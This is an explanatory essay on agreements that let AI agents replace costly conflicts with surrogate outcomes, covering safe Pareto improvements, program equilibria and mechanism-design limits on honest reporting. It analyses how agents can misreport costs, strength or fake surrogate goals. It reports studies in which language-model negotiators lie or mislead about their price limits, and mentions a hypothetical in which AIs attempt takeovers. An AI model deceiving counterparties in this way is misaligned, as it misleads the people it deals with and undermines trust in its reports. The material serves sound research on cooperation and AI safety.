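# Misrepresentation incentives when AI agents agree in advance to soften conflicts

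## Replacing a costly conflict with a cheaper outcome, and what can be misreported

When two parties fail to reach a settlement, they can end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off than a settlement would have, such as a strike, a lawsuit or a war. Some researchers in game theory and AI safety study agreements that parties could make before a dispute to replace the conflict with a less harmful result, called the surrogate outcome, if bargaining fails. Much of this work concerns AI agents, because software may be able to bind itself to such an agreement, and prove that it has done so, more easily than people and governments can. However, these agreements often depend on information that only one side has, and each side may benefit from misreporting what it knows.

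### One dispute and three ways to soften it

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Bob, a business owner who has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice, the threatener, announces that she will spend $100 on negative ads about the business unless Bob, the target, leaves the local market. We will assume that Alice also acts through an AI agent. If Bob gives in, he loses the market. If he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100, his business suffers, and nobody gains.

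Bob could prepare for this by giving his agent a surrogate goal, a new goal that draws threats away from what he originally valued. He tells the agent to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it would care about her spending $100 on ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to push Bob out of the market and costs her the same to carry out, but if Bob's agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. If the two threats are exactly equal, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so Bob may want his agent to be slightly less willing to give in to the threat of ads.

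Another option is a simulated war. The agents bargain just as they would have, but commit to honour the result of a simulation if bargaining breaks down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They instead accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. For Alice and Bob, this would replace an advertising war. If Alice would have had a 70% chance of driving Bob out, she gets a 70% chance of the market, and neither of them buys an ad.

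The agents could also agree on a fallback after their demands have clashed. A demand is the share or concession that an agent insists on, such as Bob's departure. Each agent makes the demand it would have made anyway and, if the result is wasteful, proposes something less wasteful, such as an ad campaign capped at $10. If the proposals match, the proposed outcome replaces the wasteful one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives a much grimmer example in its 2026 research agenda. Agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With a fallback in place, they still demand 50% and 80%, but both propose that, if negotiation fails, each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. This surrogate outcome is still terrible,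 but it only has to be better than the one it replaces.

In all three cases, the baseline is the default strategy, which is what an agent would have done without an agreement to soften conflict. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves every party at least as well off. Each arrangement also needs commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later choices that the other side must have good reason to believe. Without commitment, Alice could lose the lottery and run the ads anyway.

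### Why agents that could settle may still fight

Alice and Bob may not seem to need any of this. If a fight wastes money, there should be some deal they both prefer, and clever agents should find it.

The agents may fail because their demands are incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, with a delay before either can check what the other has done. Both lock in 60% and only then discover the conflict. An escape clause ("60%, unless you have already made an incompatible demand") may not solve this, because an AI may expect the other side to see the clause and exploit it by demanding more.

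Reading each other's code doesn't remove the problem either. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants that have to choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal (the person the assistant acts for) and 1 to the second, slot 2 reverses those numbers, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and everyone gets 0. Suppose each principal believes that the other has probably submitted a program that picks its own favourite slot but yields if the other program's code is "always my slot". Given that belief, each principal does best by submitting "always my slot". Both do so, and the meeting never takes place, because each was too optimistic about the other, even though neither hid a payoff.

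Private information can have the same effect. Suppose the ads would cost Bob $300 in lost sales, while leaving the market would cost him $200. Alice knows whether she would really run the ads, but Bob doesn't. Game theorists call an agent's private information its type, and here Alice has two possible types, serious and bluffing. If Bob gives in, he loses $200 for certain. If he refuses, he loses $300 if Alice is serious and nothing if she is bluffing, so refusing loses him less on average whenever the chance of a bluff is above one third. He then refuses, and if Alice is serious, she runs the ads, and both end up worse off than if he had known. Telling him she is serious doesn't help, because a bluffer would say the same. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues note a similar difficulty with paying her to go away, because the right sum depends on what Bob expects her to do if he doesn't pay.

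Even when the parties have complete information and can divide the prize, a settlement can fail because they can't commit to it. The Effective Altruism Foundation, discussing its research agenda on cooperation and conflict, gives the example of a state whose power is growing relative to its rival's. The rising state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining rival may prefer to fight now.

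Another obstacle, which did the most to shape the agreements researchers later proposed, is that the parties may disagree about what would happen without a deal, and so about whether the deal is an improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they get −9 each. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and turns down the coin toss.

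### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is meant to get around that disagreement. It changes how agents play so that every party is at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It is called "safe" because nobody has to estimate how the original dispute would have gone.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) presented the formal theory in a conference paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Later work usually cites the full journal version as 2022.

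In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to hold oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If both demand it, there is a devastating war if both have armies and no war if neither does. An unarmed country facing an armed one gets invaded, so having an army is better whatever the other side does. By default, both countries arm, and war is a real possibility. The parliaments can't put a probability on it because they can't predict what the commissions will decide, and wouldn't have needed to delegate if they could.

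Under the proposed agreement, both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army and tell them to treat an unarmed clash, in which both demand the desert, as exactly as bad as war. A parliament could do this by paying its commission according to the altered values. The commissions therefore face the same dilemma with the same stakes as before, but the actual outcome if both demand the desert is harmless.

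Π(G) is the outcome that the representatives, here the commissions, reach when they play game G. The original players, here the parliaments, are uncertain about Π(G), but a modified game G′ is an SPI on G if it is certain that u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every original player, where u measures what the original players care about, not what they told their representatives to care about. Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions to justify expecting the commissions to behave in the altered game as they would have in the original.

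An action is strictly dominated if another action gives its player more whatever the other players do. The first assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action from the game does not change how they play. In the desert case, this removes both unarmed actions from the original game, leaving "demand with an army" and "refrain with an army".

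The other assumption is that, after deleting all dominated actions, representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabelling the actions turns one into the other, up to a change in the scale and zero point of each player's utility. Formally, uᵢ(a) = λᵢuᵢ′(Φ(a)) + cᵢ for every outcome a and player i, where Φ is the relabelling and λᵢ is positive. The altered desert game, with its unarmed actions and copied values, has the same structure as the armed part of the original.

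Together, these assumptions imply that the commissions both demand without armies exactly when they would otherwise have gone to war, and that the other outcomes match up in the same way. By the countries' own values, the only change is that a harmless clash replaces the war. So the agreement is an SPI, and a strict one if war was possible. More generally, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a modified game is an SPI if and only if some correspondence of this kind links the two games and never makes a player worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have since simplified the theory by building both assumptions into the definition. They use token games, in which players make harmless symbolic moves that they have committed to turn into real actions.

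Both assumptions are fairly weak, and they are consistent with each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this by imagining representatives who each own a book with one page for every possible game structure. Each representative strips a game of its dominated actions, finds the matching page, and does what it recommends. Real players might be influenced by how a game is presented, because people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and that option can differ between two games with identical payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that one could treat such context as extra information, separate from the actions and payoffs that define a game. The assumption would then either not cover games where context matters, or require translating the context along with the actions. Their model assumes that no context affects the decision.

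The assumption about dominated actions seems to me the shakier of the two where AI agents are concerned.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this assumption becomes implausible if representatives can make further commitments of their own or play repeatedly. Yet AI agents are good candidates for these agreements because they can make commitments. The theory requires agents that can bind themselves when they adopt the agreement and then play the resulting game without binding themselves further.

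### Programs that read each other

Nothing so far stops Aliceland from sending its army while Bobbesia keeps to the agreement. To prevent this, each parliament's instruction has to depend on the other's. The standard model for this is a program game, in which each player submits a program, every program can read the others before acting, and the programs' outputs are the players' moves.

The classic example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in ordinary play both defect. DiGiovanni and colleagues credit McAfee with a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the same device and gave a short proof that it works. Suppose each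 player gets a from mutual cooperation and d from mutual defection, with a greater than d. If both players submit the program, the texts match and each gets a. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the deviator gets at most d. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

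The players must submit exactly the same text, because a difference of even one character leads to defection. They do not need to trust each other or interact repeatedly.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that program equilibria can yield any payoffs achievable in the game, provided each player gets at least its threat point, the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. Cooperation is therefore possible, but the result doesn't determine which deal the players reach, which was the problem in Chicken. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore combine program equilibrium with SPIs. In their desert example, each player's program lets its representative play the altered game if the other player's program is identical, and otherwise demands with an army. They prove that players can sustain any SPI in a program equilibrium, as long as default play gives each of them at least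 its threat point.

Code that both sides can read can show that a promise is binding, but it can't guarantee that the facts behind the promise are right. Alice's program may prove that she will honour the advertising lottery even if she made up the 70% figure in it.

### What each side can misreport

Costs and preferences are the most obvious things to misreport. Alice knows better than Bob what it would cost her to run the ads or to burn the money, and Bob knows better than Alice how much the ads would hurt him. Baumann (2018) points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that if the ads are cheaper for Alice, she will keep threatening to run them and the surrogate goal will fail. Bob can guard against this by making the surrogate threat more attractive to her, but doing so somewhat weakens his bargaining position. Alice therefore has a reason to say that burning money is very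 expensive for her, whether or not it is. Bob would like her to think that the ads would barely reduce his sales. Baumann (2019) later models the threatener's side of this in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

Reported strength matters most when the surrogate outcome is a simulated war decided by lottery. Suppose the market is worth $1,000 to Alice and her true chance of winning it is 50%. If she can get the lottery to use 70% instead, she gains $200 on average. The same exaggeration would not help her once a real advertising war had started.

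Players can also lie about how they expected the game to go. In the Chicken example, a player who privately thinks the coin toss is a good deal can claim to be certain of getting 5 and hold out for better terms. Sauerberg and Oesterheld warn that players may claim to expect their preferred result whatever they believe. Because the lie is about a belief, even a full record of the player's resources and potential losses wouldn't expose it.

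A surrogate goal may be fake. Bob could announce that his agent now dreads the burning of money, wait for Alice to threaten exactly that, and ignore her. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considers this temptation, using the example of an agent that claims to care about preventing a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. A threatener who sees through the pretence goes back to threatening what the target really values. A target whose surrogate goal is sincere may still be suspected of faking it. As Baumann notes in a 2018 post, a good surrogate goal doesn't interfere with ordinary activities, so the agent rarely does anything that would show it cares about the goal.

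An owner can also misdescribe an agent by accident. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested language models on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would be equally burdensome for the threatener. Simply prompting a model to adopt the surrogate goal was much worse at making its responses to the two threats match than fine-tuning it, or than a procedure that translates the surrogate threat into an ordinary one and then answers that in a separate context. An owner who relied on the prompt alone could sincerely but wrongly tell Alice that the agent treats both threats alike.

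Finally, an agent can misstate how hard it would have bargained without the agreement. All of these arrangements start from the default demands, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents may choose higher "original" demands because they expect the agreement to soften any conflict. In the negotiation over the successor's values, A would have asked for 50% with the doomsday device in play. Once A knows that the device will stay off, it might write 65% into its program and present that as what it had always meant to demand. B can read the 65% in A's code but can't tell from it what A would have demanded without the agreement.

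## The revelation principle and the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit on honest bargaining

Since each side may gain by misreporting, it makes sense to look for a bargaining procedure in which honesty is each side's best strategy. Economists call this problem mechanism design. A mechanism is any set of rules that turns what the parties say and do into an outcome. Examples include an exchange of offers, a sealed-bid auction, and a program that both agents report to. The revelation principle lets economists study every possible mechanism by looking only at those in which agents report their types honestly. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem uses this principle to show that, under fairly ordinary conditions, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile deal.

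### Why one proof can cover every procedure

In an equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, however complicated, each type of each agent does as well as it can on average, given how the other side behaves and which types it might have.

Now suppose a program replaces the procedure. Each agent privately reports its type, and the program works out what that type would have done in the old equilibrium, does it on the agent's behalf, and announces the result. If Alice could gain by reporting a false type, she could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as that type would have acted, so the agents would not have been in equilibrium. The new procedure is therefore incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and this equilibrium leads to the same outcomes as the old one.

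This doesn't make anyone less greedy. Suppose a seller who values an object at $40 asks for $52 in the old equilibrium. In the new procedure, she reports $40 and the program sets her asking price at $52. She can report honestly because the program adds the same markup she would have added herself.

Proving that no honest-reporting procedure can achieve some result therefore proves that no procedure can. This includes procedures with many rounds of offers, procedures with an AI mediator, and procedures nobody has invented yet.

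The argument assumes that the program always follows its announced rules. If Bob could see Alice's report of $40 and reopen the talks, she would stop reporting $40. The argument also assumes that any type can make any report, so it doesn't cover agents that can prove their types.

In practice, an honest-reporting program may have other equilibria besides the honest one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example in which two agents each do best by being honest if the other is honest, and by lying if the other lies. He proves that the principle holds in every setting only for a designer who assumes that the agents will play the designer's favourite equilibrium. With unrestricted payments and independent types, a designer can get arbitrarily close to the same result with a program whose only equilibrium is honest. Impossibility proofs still hold,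 because a result that can't be achieved in the best equilibrium can't be achieved in any other.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller who owns a single object and a buyer who may want it. They assume the following:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the probabilities for the other side's value.
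- The two values are independent, so knowing one says nothing about the other.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both sides are risk neutral, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.
- Either side can refuse to take part after learning its own value.

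Under these conditions, no mechanism is at once incentive compatible, interim individually rational and ex post efficient. Ex post efficiency here means that the object changes hands if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies the same three requirements to AI agents and cites the theorem as a case where efficiency and incentive compatibility cannot both hold.

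The proof works by adding up what honesty costs. Consider a buyer who values the object at $80. He could claim to value it at $79. He would then get the object exactly as often as a $79 buyer and pay exactly as much, but would enjoy it $1 more each time he got it. To keep him honest, the mechanism must leave him better off than the $79 buyer by at least $1 times the chance that the $79 buyer gets the object. The $79 buyer needs a similar advantage over the $78 buyer, and so on down to the lowest type. In the limit of very small steps, the expected gain of a buyer with value b is

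U(b) = U(lowest) + ∫ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the chance that a buyer with value t gets the object, and the integral runs from the lowest value up to b. Economists call the integral the buyer's information rent. The seller needs a rent too, which grows as her value falls, because she is tempted to claim a higher value than she has.

Ex post efficiency determines how often each type trades and therefore the rents, which no choice of payments can shrink. Charging everyone an entry fee could balance the mechanism's budget, but the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest value have no rent to pay it from, so they would refuse to take part.

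What remains is to compare the rents with the gains from trade. Let F(t) be the chance that the seller's value is below t, and G(t) the chance that the buyer's is. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the rents exceed the gains by

∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt,

taken over the range where the two intervals overlap. This is always positive if they overlap at all, so someone outside the deal would have to pay the difference.

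### Values between 0 and 1

In a simple example, the seller's value s and the buyer's value b are both uniform on [0,1], meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the two trade whenever b is greater than s, they trade half the time. The average gain from trade is 1/6, counting a failed deal as zero.

A buyer with value b trades with probability b, the chance that the seller's value is lower. His rent is therefore b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. A seller with value s trades with probability 1 − s and needs a rent of (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The rents add up to 1/3, but trade creates an average surplus of only 1/6, so the shortfall is 1/6.

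Such a subsidy could let the buyer pay the seller's reported value while the seller receives the buyer's reported value. If the seller reports 0.2 and the buyer reports 0.8, the buyer pays 0.2, the seller receives 0.8, and an outsider adds the missing 0.6. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, because its price depends only on the other's report. But each side now receives the full gain from the trade, so the outsider has to pay an amount equal to that gain.

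Without a subsidy, the best possible rule has them trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain from trade is then 9/64, or about 84% of the efficient amount. The lost trades are the least valuable ones, but they make up 7/16 of all worthwhile trades.

A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12, where values range from 0 to 1. If that range represents $0 to $100, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48. They don't trade, although a deal would have been worth $20.

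| Rule | They trade when | Chance of trade | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with an outside subsidy of 1/6 | b > s | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | b − s ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s < 1/2 < b | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Most profitable rule for a broker | b − s ≥ 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12, of which the broker keeps half |

The fixed price does rather well for a rule that needs only a yes or no from each side. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows more generally that private information need not prevent more than half the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. The broker's rule would matter if a company ran the platform on which AI agents settle their disputes, because a profit-maximizing company blocks more deals than private information does.

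### From a sale to a softened conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) connects failed sales with avoidable conflicts between AI agents. In both cases, an agent that demands more gets a better deal if the other side accepts, but the other side is more likely to refuse.

To turn the sale into an agreement about conflict, suppose Alice and Bob are heading for an advertising war. The war would cost each of them between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own cost. They could replace the war with the kind of lottery described earlier, but that would first require a $100 audit of both agents' code to make sure the lottery is binding. The lottery is worth it only if the war would cost them more than $100 in total.

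Suppose Alice pays for the $100 audit and Bob contributes. If the war would have cost Alice $60, the audit leaves her $40 worse off, so she is like a seller who values her object at $40. Bob is like a buyer who values it at whatever the war would have cost him. Both values are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, so the results above carry over. Each side is tempted to understate what a war would cost it, so that the other will pay for the audit. Without a subsidy, even the best procedure replaces the war only if the war would cost the two sides at least $125 in total. If it would cost them $60 each, they fight and lose $120 in total, even though the audit would have cost only $100.

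The translation also shows when the theorem matters little. If the audit were free, every type would be at least as well off with the lottery as with the war, and the two sides could adopt the lottery without any payments or reports. In the sale, this corresponds to ranges of value that don't overlap. For example, a seller whose value is at most $40 and a buyer whose value is at least $50 can always trade at $45. With a $10 audit, the ranges overlap only a little, and the shortfall is about $9, compared with an average gain of about $90. So private costs are a serious obstacle only when it is unclear whether replacing the conflict is worthwhile. It may be unclear because the agreement is expensive, or because one side gets something from the conflict that the surrogate outcome can't provide.

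This relies on both sides knowing the odds of winning the war. Private information about strength is a different problem. The theorem assumes that each side's value depends only on its own information, but one side's strength also affects what the other can expect from fighting.

Refusal is also more complicated in a conflict. A seller who refuses to sell keeps the object, but if Alice refuses the lottery, her payoff depends on what Bob does next. He may give in, and he may draw conclusions about her costs from her refusal.

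The theorem also depends on how the parties value money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that a dollar is worth the same with or without the object, and shows that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't change the parties' preferences too much. Some agents may be unable to pay each other, for example when they are choosing between several surrogate outcomes. They then face the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) discusses as another limit on mechanism design for AI agents. If there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may rank them in any order, honesty is always best only under rules that let one agent dictate the result.

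Finally, the theorem needs a continuous range of types, whereas the earlier example had only two, serious and bluffing. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample with two types on each side. The seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2 is perfectly efficient, because the only worthwhile trade is between the seller with value 1 and the buyer with value 3, and both accept. Adding a small probability of every value in between makes perfect efficiency impossible, but the price of 2 would still capture nearly all the gains from trade.

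### Ways around the limit

An outside subsidy works, but it is poor value if the outsider cares only about the two parties. In the uniform case, the outsider pays 1/6 on average to raise the gains from 9/64 to 1/6, an improvement of about 0.026. The subsidy makes more sense if the conflict would also hurt bystanders.

Agents can avoid the need for a subsidy by signing the agreement before they learn their types. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that are honest, efficient and free of subsidies, but leave some types worse off than if they had refused. These mechanisms charge or pay each agent according to the average effect of its report on the other, which aligns each agent's interest with the joint interest. In the audit example, such a mechanism can give Alice and Bob an average gain of $8.33 each, so both should sign if they don't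 yet know their costs. If they already know them, anyone whose war would cost less than about $41 expects to lose by signing and will refuse. How far in advance AI agents make their agreements therefore matters a great deal, as does whether they can bind themselves not to leave later.

Correlated types help because one side's report can be used to check the other's. Suppose advertising prices affect both sides, so that Alice and Bob have the same level of costs, high or low, 80% of the time. If Alice reports low costs, she has to take a bet that pays her $10 if Bob also reports low costs and loses her $40 if he reports high ones. If she is honest, she breaks even on average (0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $40 = 0). If her costs are really high, she loses $30 on average (0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $40). Larger stakes would deter larger lies without costing an honest agent anything on average. But both sides must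 know the correlation and be able to afford the losses. Someone must also take the other side of the bet, and if Bob takes it, he has a reason to report high costs even if his are low.

One exception depends on who owns the asset at the start. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, study partners who each own a share of an asset and want to give all of it to whoever values it most. Their model keeps most of the theorem's assumptions and draws all the partners' values from the same distribution. Efficiency is still impossible if one partner owns everything, but it is always possible if the partners own equal shares.

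A part-owner has less to gain from lying because it doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, and a seller wants to exaggerate the asset's value while a buyer wants to understate it. If there are two partners with values uniform on [0,1], and one partner's share is r, the rents add up to 1/3 − r(1 − r), while the gains from giving the asset to the partner who values it more are still 1/6. Efficiency is therefore possible if r(1 − r) is at least 1/6, so each share must be between about 0.21 and 0.79. With equal shares, the rents are 1/12, which leaves half the gains over.

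This suggests an improvement on the lottery between Alice and Bob. Cramton and colleagues discuss a US government plan to hand out cellular telephone licences by lottery. They point out that a lottery creates a single owner, so resale then runs into the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem. It is better to treat each applicant's chance of winning as a share and let the applicants bid before the draw. In the uniform case, this works if Alice has a 70% chance of winning the market and Bob has 30%, but a split of 90% and 10% is too uneven.

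For equal shares, a simple auction is enough. The higher bidder gets the asset and pays the other bidder half of a price between the two bids, and nobody needs to know the distribution of values to set the rules. With two partners and uniformly distributed values, this auction works as long as neither share is above 57.7%. More unequal shares require additional payments to the larger owner, and the designer must know the distribution to calculate them. In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, a survey, Moldovanu finds that differences in information become a major obstacle in their own right when each side's value depends on what the other knows, for instance if Alice has done market research that Bob hasn't seen.

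### How often language models misstate their values

Several experiments from 2026 measure how language models bargain when they have private values, but all of them involve ordinary deals rather than deals that replace a conflict.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and table salt, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the prices crossed. They tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, running 80 negotiations per model in each condition. In some conditions, one side knew both parties' price limits while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. The judge was GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested. It saw both true limits and rated the better-informed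 side's honesty about its own limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest).

The better-informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a seller whose true minimum was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price", about 51% more.

It is less clear how often the agents lied outright. On a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave the lowest score to about 3% of the sellers it rated, while two other judge models gave it to 13% and 25%. A human who rated 20 negotiations was stricter than all three judges, and agreed most with the one that found the most lies. But the human was one of the researchers, and 20 cases is very few.

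The misleading statements didn't seem to help much. The side that knew both limits usually got less than half of the gains. Uninformed agents tended to open with extreme offers, in about two thirds of cases beyond what the other side could accept, while informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that lying was associated with slightly better deals. The study ran 13 models through negotiation exercises from business school courses, in which each side's preferences and alternatives to a deal were private. Judge models counted lies of any kind, not only lies about values. Rates differed widely between models, with about 11 lies per 100 messages for Grok-4 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. They were often higher when only the price was at stake, rising from 23 to 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In negotiations over several issues, telling one more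 lie per message than the opponent was associated with getting about 3 percentage points more of the gains. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the lies caused the better deals.

Two experiments with AI negotiators provide little evidence about the deals that private information prevents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues always set the buyer's limit above the seller's, so a worthwhile deal was always possible, and the agents reached one at least 97% of the time. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) included cases where no worthwhile deal existed. In 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, even the strongest left some gains unrealized, which the researchers relate to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. But models also sometimes accepted deals that were worse than walking away, which the theorem assumes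 agents never do, so mistakes may explain some of the lost gains.

Training a model solely to maximize its own gains can make it less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way, its honesty score fell by about 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. Training one model to play both roles against itself also led to fewer deals and reduced total gains by up to 14% of what was available.

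Agents may not be honest even when a mechanism makes honesty the best policy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that in auctions where bidding one's true value is always optimal, whether agents were truthful depended on the model.

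## Hidden strength and agreements never to fight

Alice and Bob could replace their advertising war with a lottery, whatever the war would have cost them, because both knew the odds of winning it. But often each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Unlike how much Alice minds spending money, her strength affects Bob's chance of winning. Suppose she has prepared a much better ad campaign than Bob expects. If he knew about it, he would expect less from fighting and would accept a smaller share of the market to avoid it. A believable claim to be strong therefore earns a better deal, and an agent that really is strong may refuse to keep the peace unless it gets that deal.

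### Why the strong can't simply say so

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight when both would save money by agreeing on the result beforehand. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth an expected $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

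This range can vanish if the states disagree about p. If each is certain of winning, each values the war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. But Fearon argues that rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't. Each side should realize that its estimate leaves out what the other knows. Both could gain by sharing what they know, so their failure to do so needs an explanation.

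Fearon argues that states want a good deal as well as peace. In his model, state B makes an announcement about its strength or resolve, state A then seizes as much territory as it likes, and B either accepts this or fights. If some announcement led A to seize less, B would make it whether or not it was true. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

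A strong side may also have reasons to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own reformed army. Fearon points out that Russia would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced that it was stronger than Russia thought, and that explaining how it planned to win might have made the plan fail.

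States can make their claims more convincing by doing something costly, such as mobilizing troops. But this works only if a weaker or less determined state would be afraid to do the same, usually because of a real risk of war.

### A prize too small for two strong agents

Suppose the market is worth $1,000 and an advertising war would destroy a fifth of that, leaving $800 for the winner. Alice and Bob are each independently strong with probability q, and each knows only their own strength. A strong agent beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equally matched agents each win half the time.

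The two agents could try to agree never to fight. Each would report its strength, and they would divide the market accordingly. By the revelation principle, we only need to consider agreements under which both report honestly. But if they never fight, an agent's real strength affects its share only through its report. If reporting "strong" earned more on average than reporting "weak", every weak agent would report that it was strong. Both reports must therefore earn the same expected share, and that share has to be large enough for a strong agent to accept.

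A strong agent's expected payoff from war, as a fraction of the prize, is

0.8 × (q/2 + 0.9(1 − q)).

If q is 20%, this comes to 0.656, or $656. Alice and Bob would each need at least that much, for a total of at least $1,312, but the market is worth only $1,000. No agreement can therefore guarantee peace, even though for every possible pair of strengths there is a peaceful division that both agents would prefer to war. Both agents are strong only 4% of the time, but an agreement that guaranteed peace would always have to give each of them as much as a strong agent needs, because their strength is hidden.

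If q is 80%, a strong agent expects only $464 from war, and an equal split satisfies everyone. The equal split stops working when q falls below 68.75%. Peace is easier when strong agents are common because a strong agent is most eager to fight when it expects a weak opponent.

Signing early helps, as it does with private costs. An agent that hasn't yet learned its own strength expects $400 from war whatever q is, so it would gladly accept half the market.

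### A lottery with reported odds

The same problem affects a lottery that is supposed to match the odds of war. Suppose an agent that claims to be strong gets a 90% chance against one that claims to be weak, and each gets 50% if their claims match. Claiming to be strong then always raises an agent's chance by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90% if the other side claims to be weak and from 10% to 50% if it claims to be strong. Every agent therefore claims to be strong, and the lottery becomes a coin toss worth $500 to each side.

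Weak agents accept the coin toss. A strong agent refuses it if war is worth more than $500, which is the case whenever q is below 68.75%. Below that threshold, there is a war whenever at least one side is strong, which happens 36% of the time when q is 20% and 84% of the time when q is 60%.

Two weak agents would both claim to be strong, then toss the same coin they would have tossed if nobody had asked them anything. Because both would be satisfied, the lottery could still look like a success for a while, and an observer might wrongly credit the reported odds.

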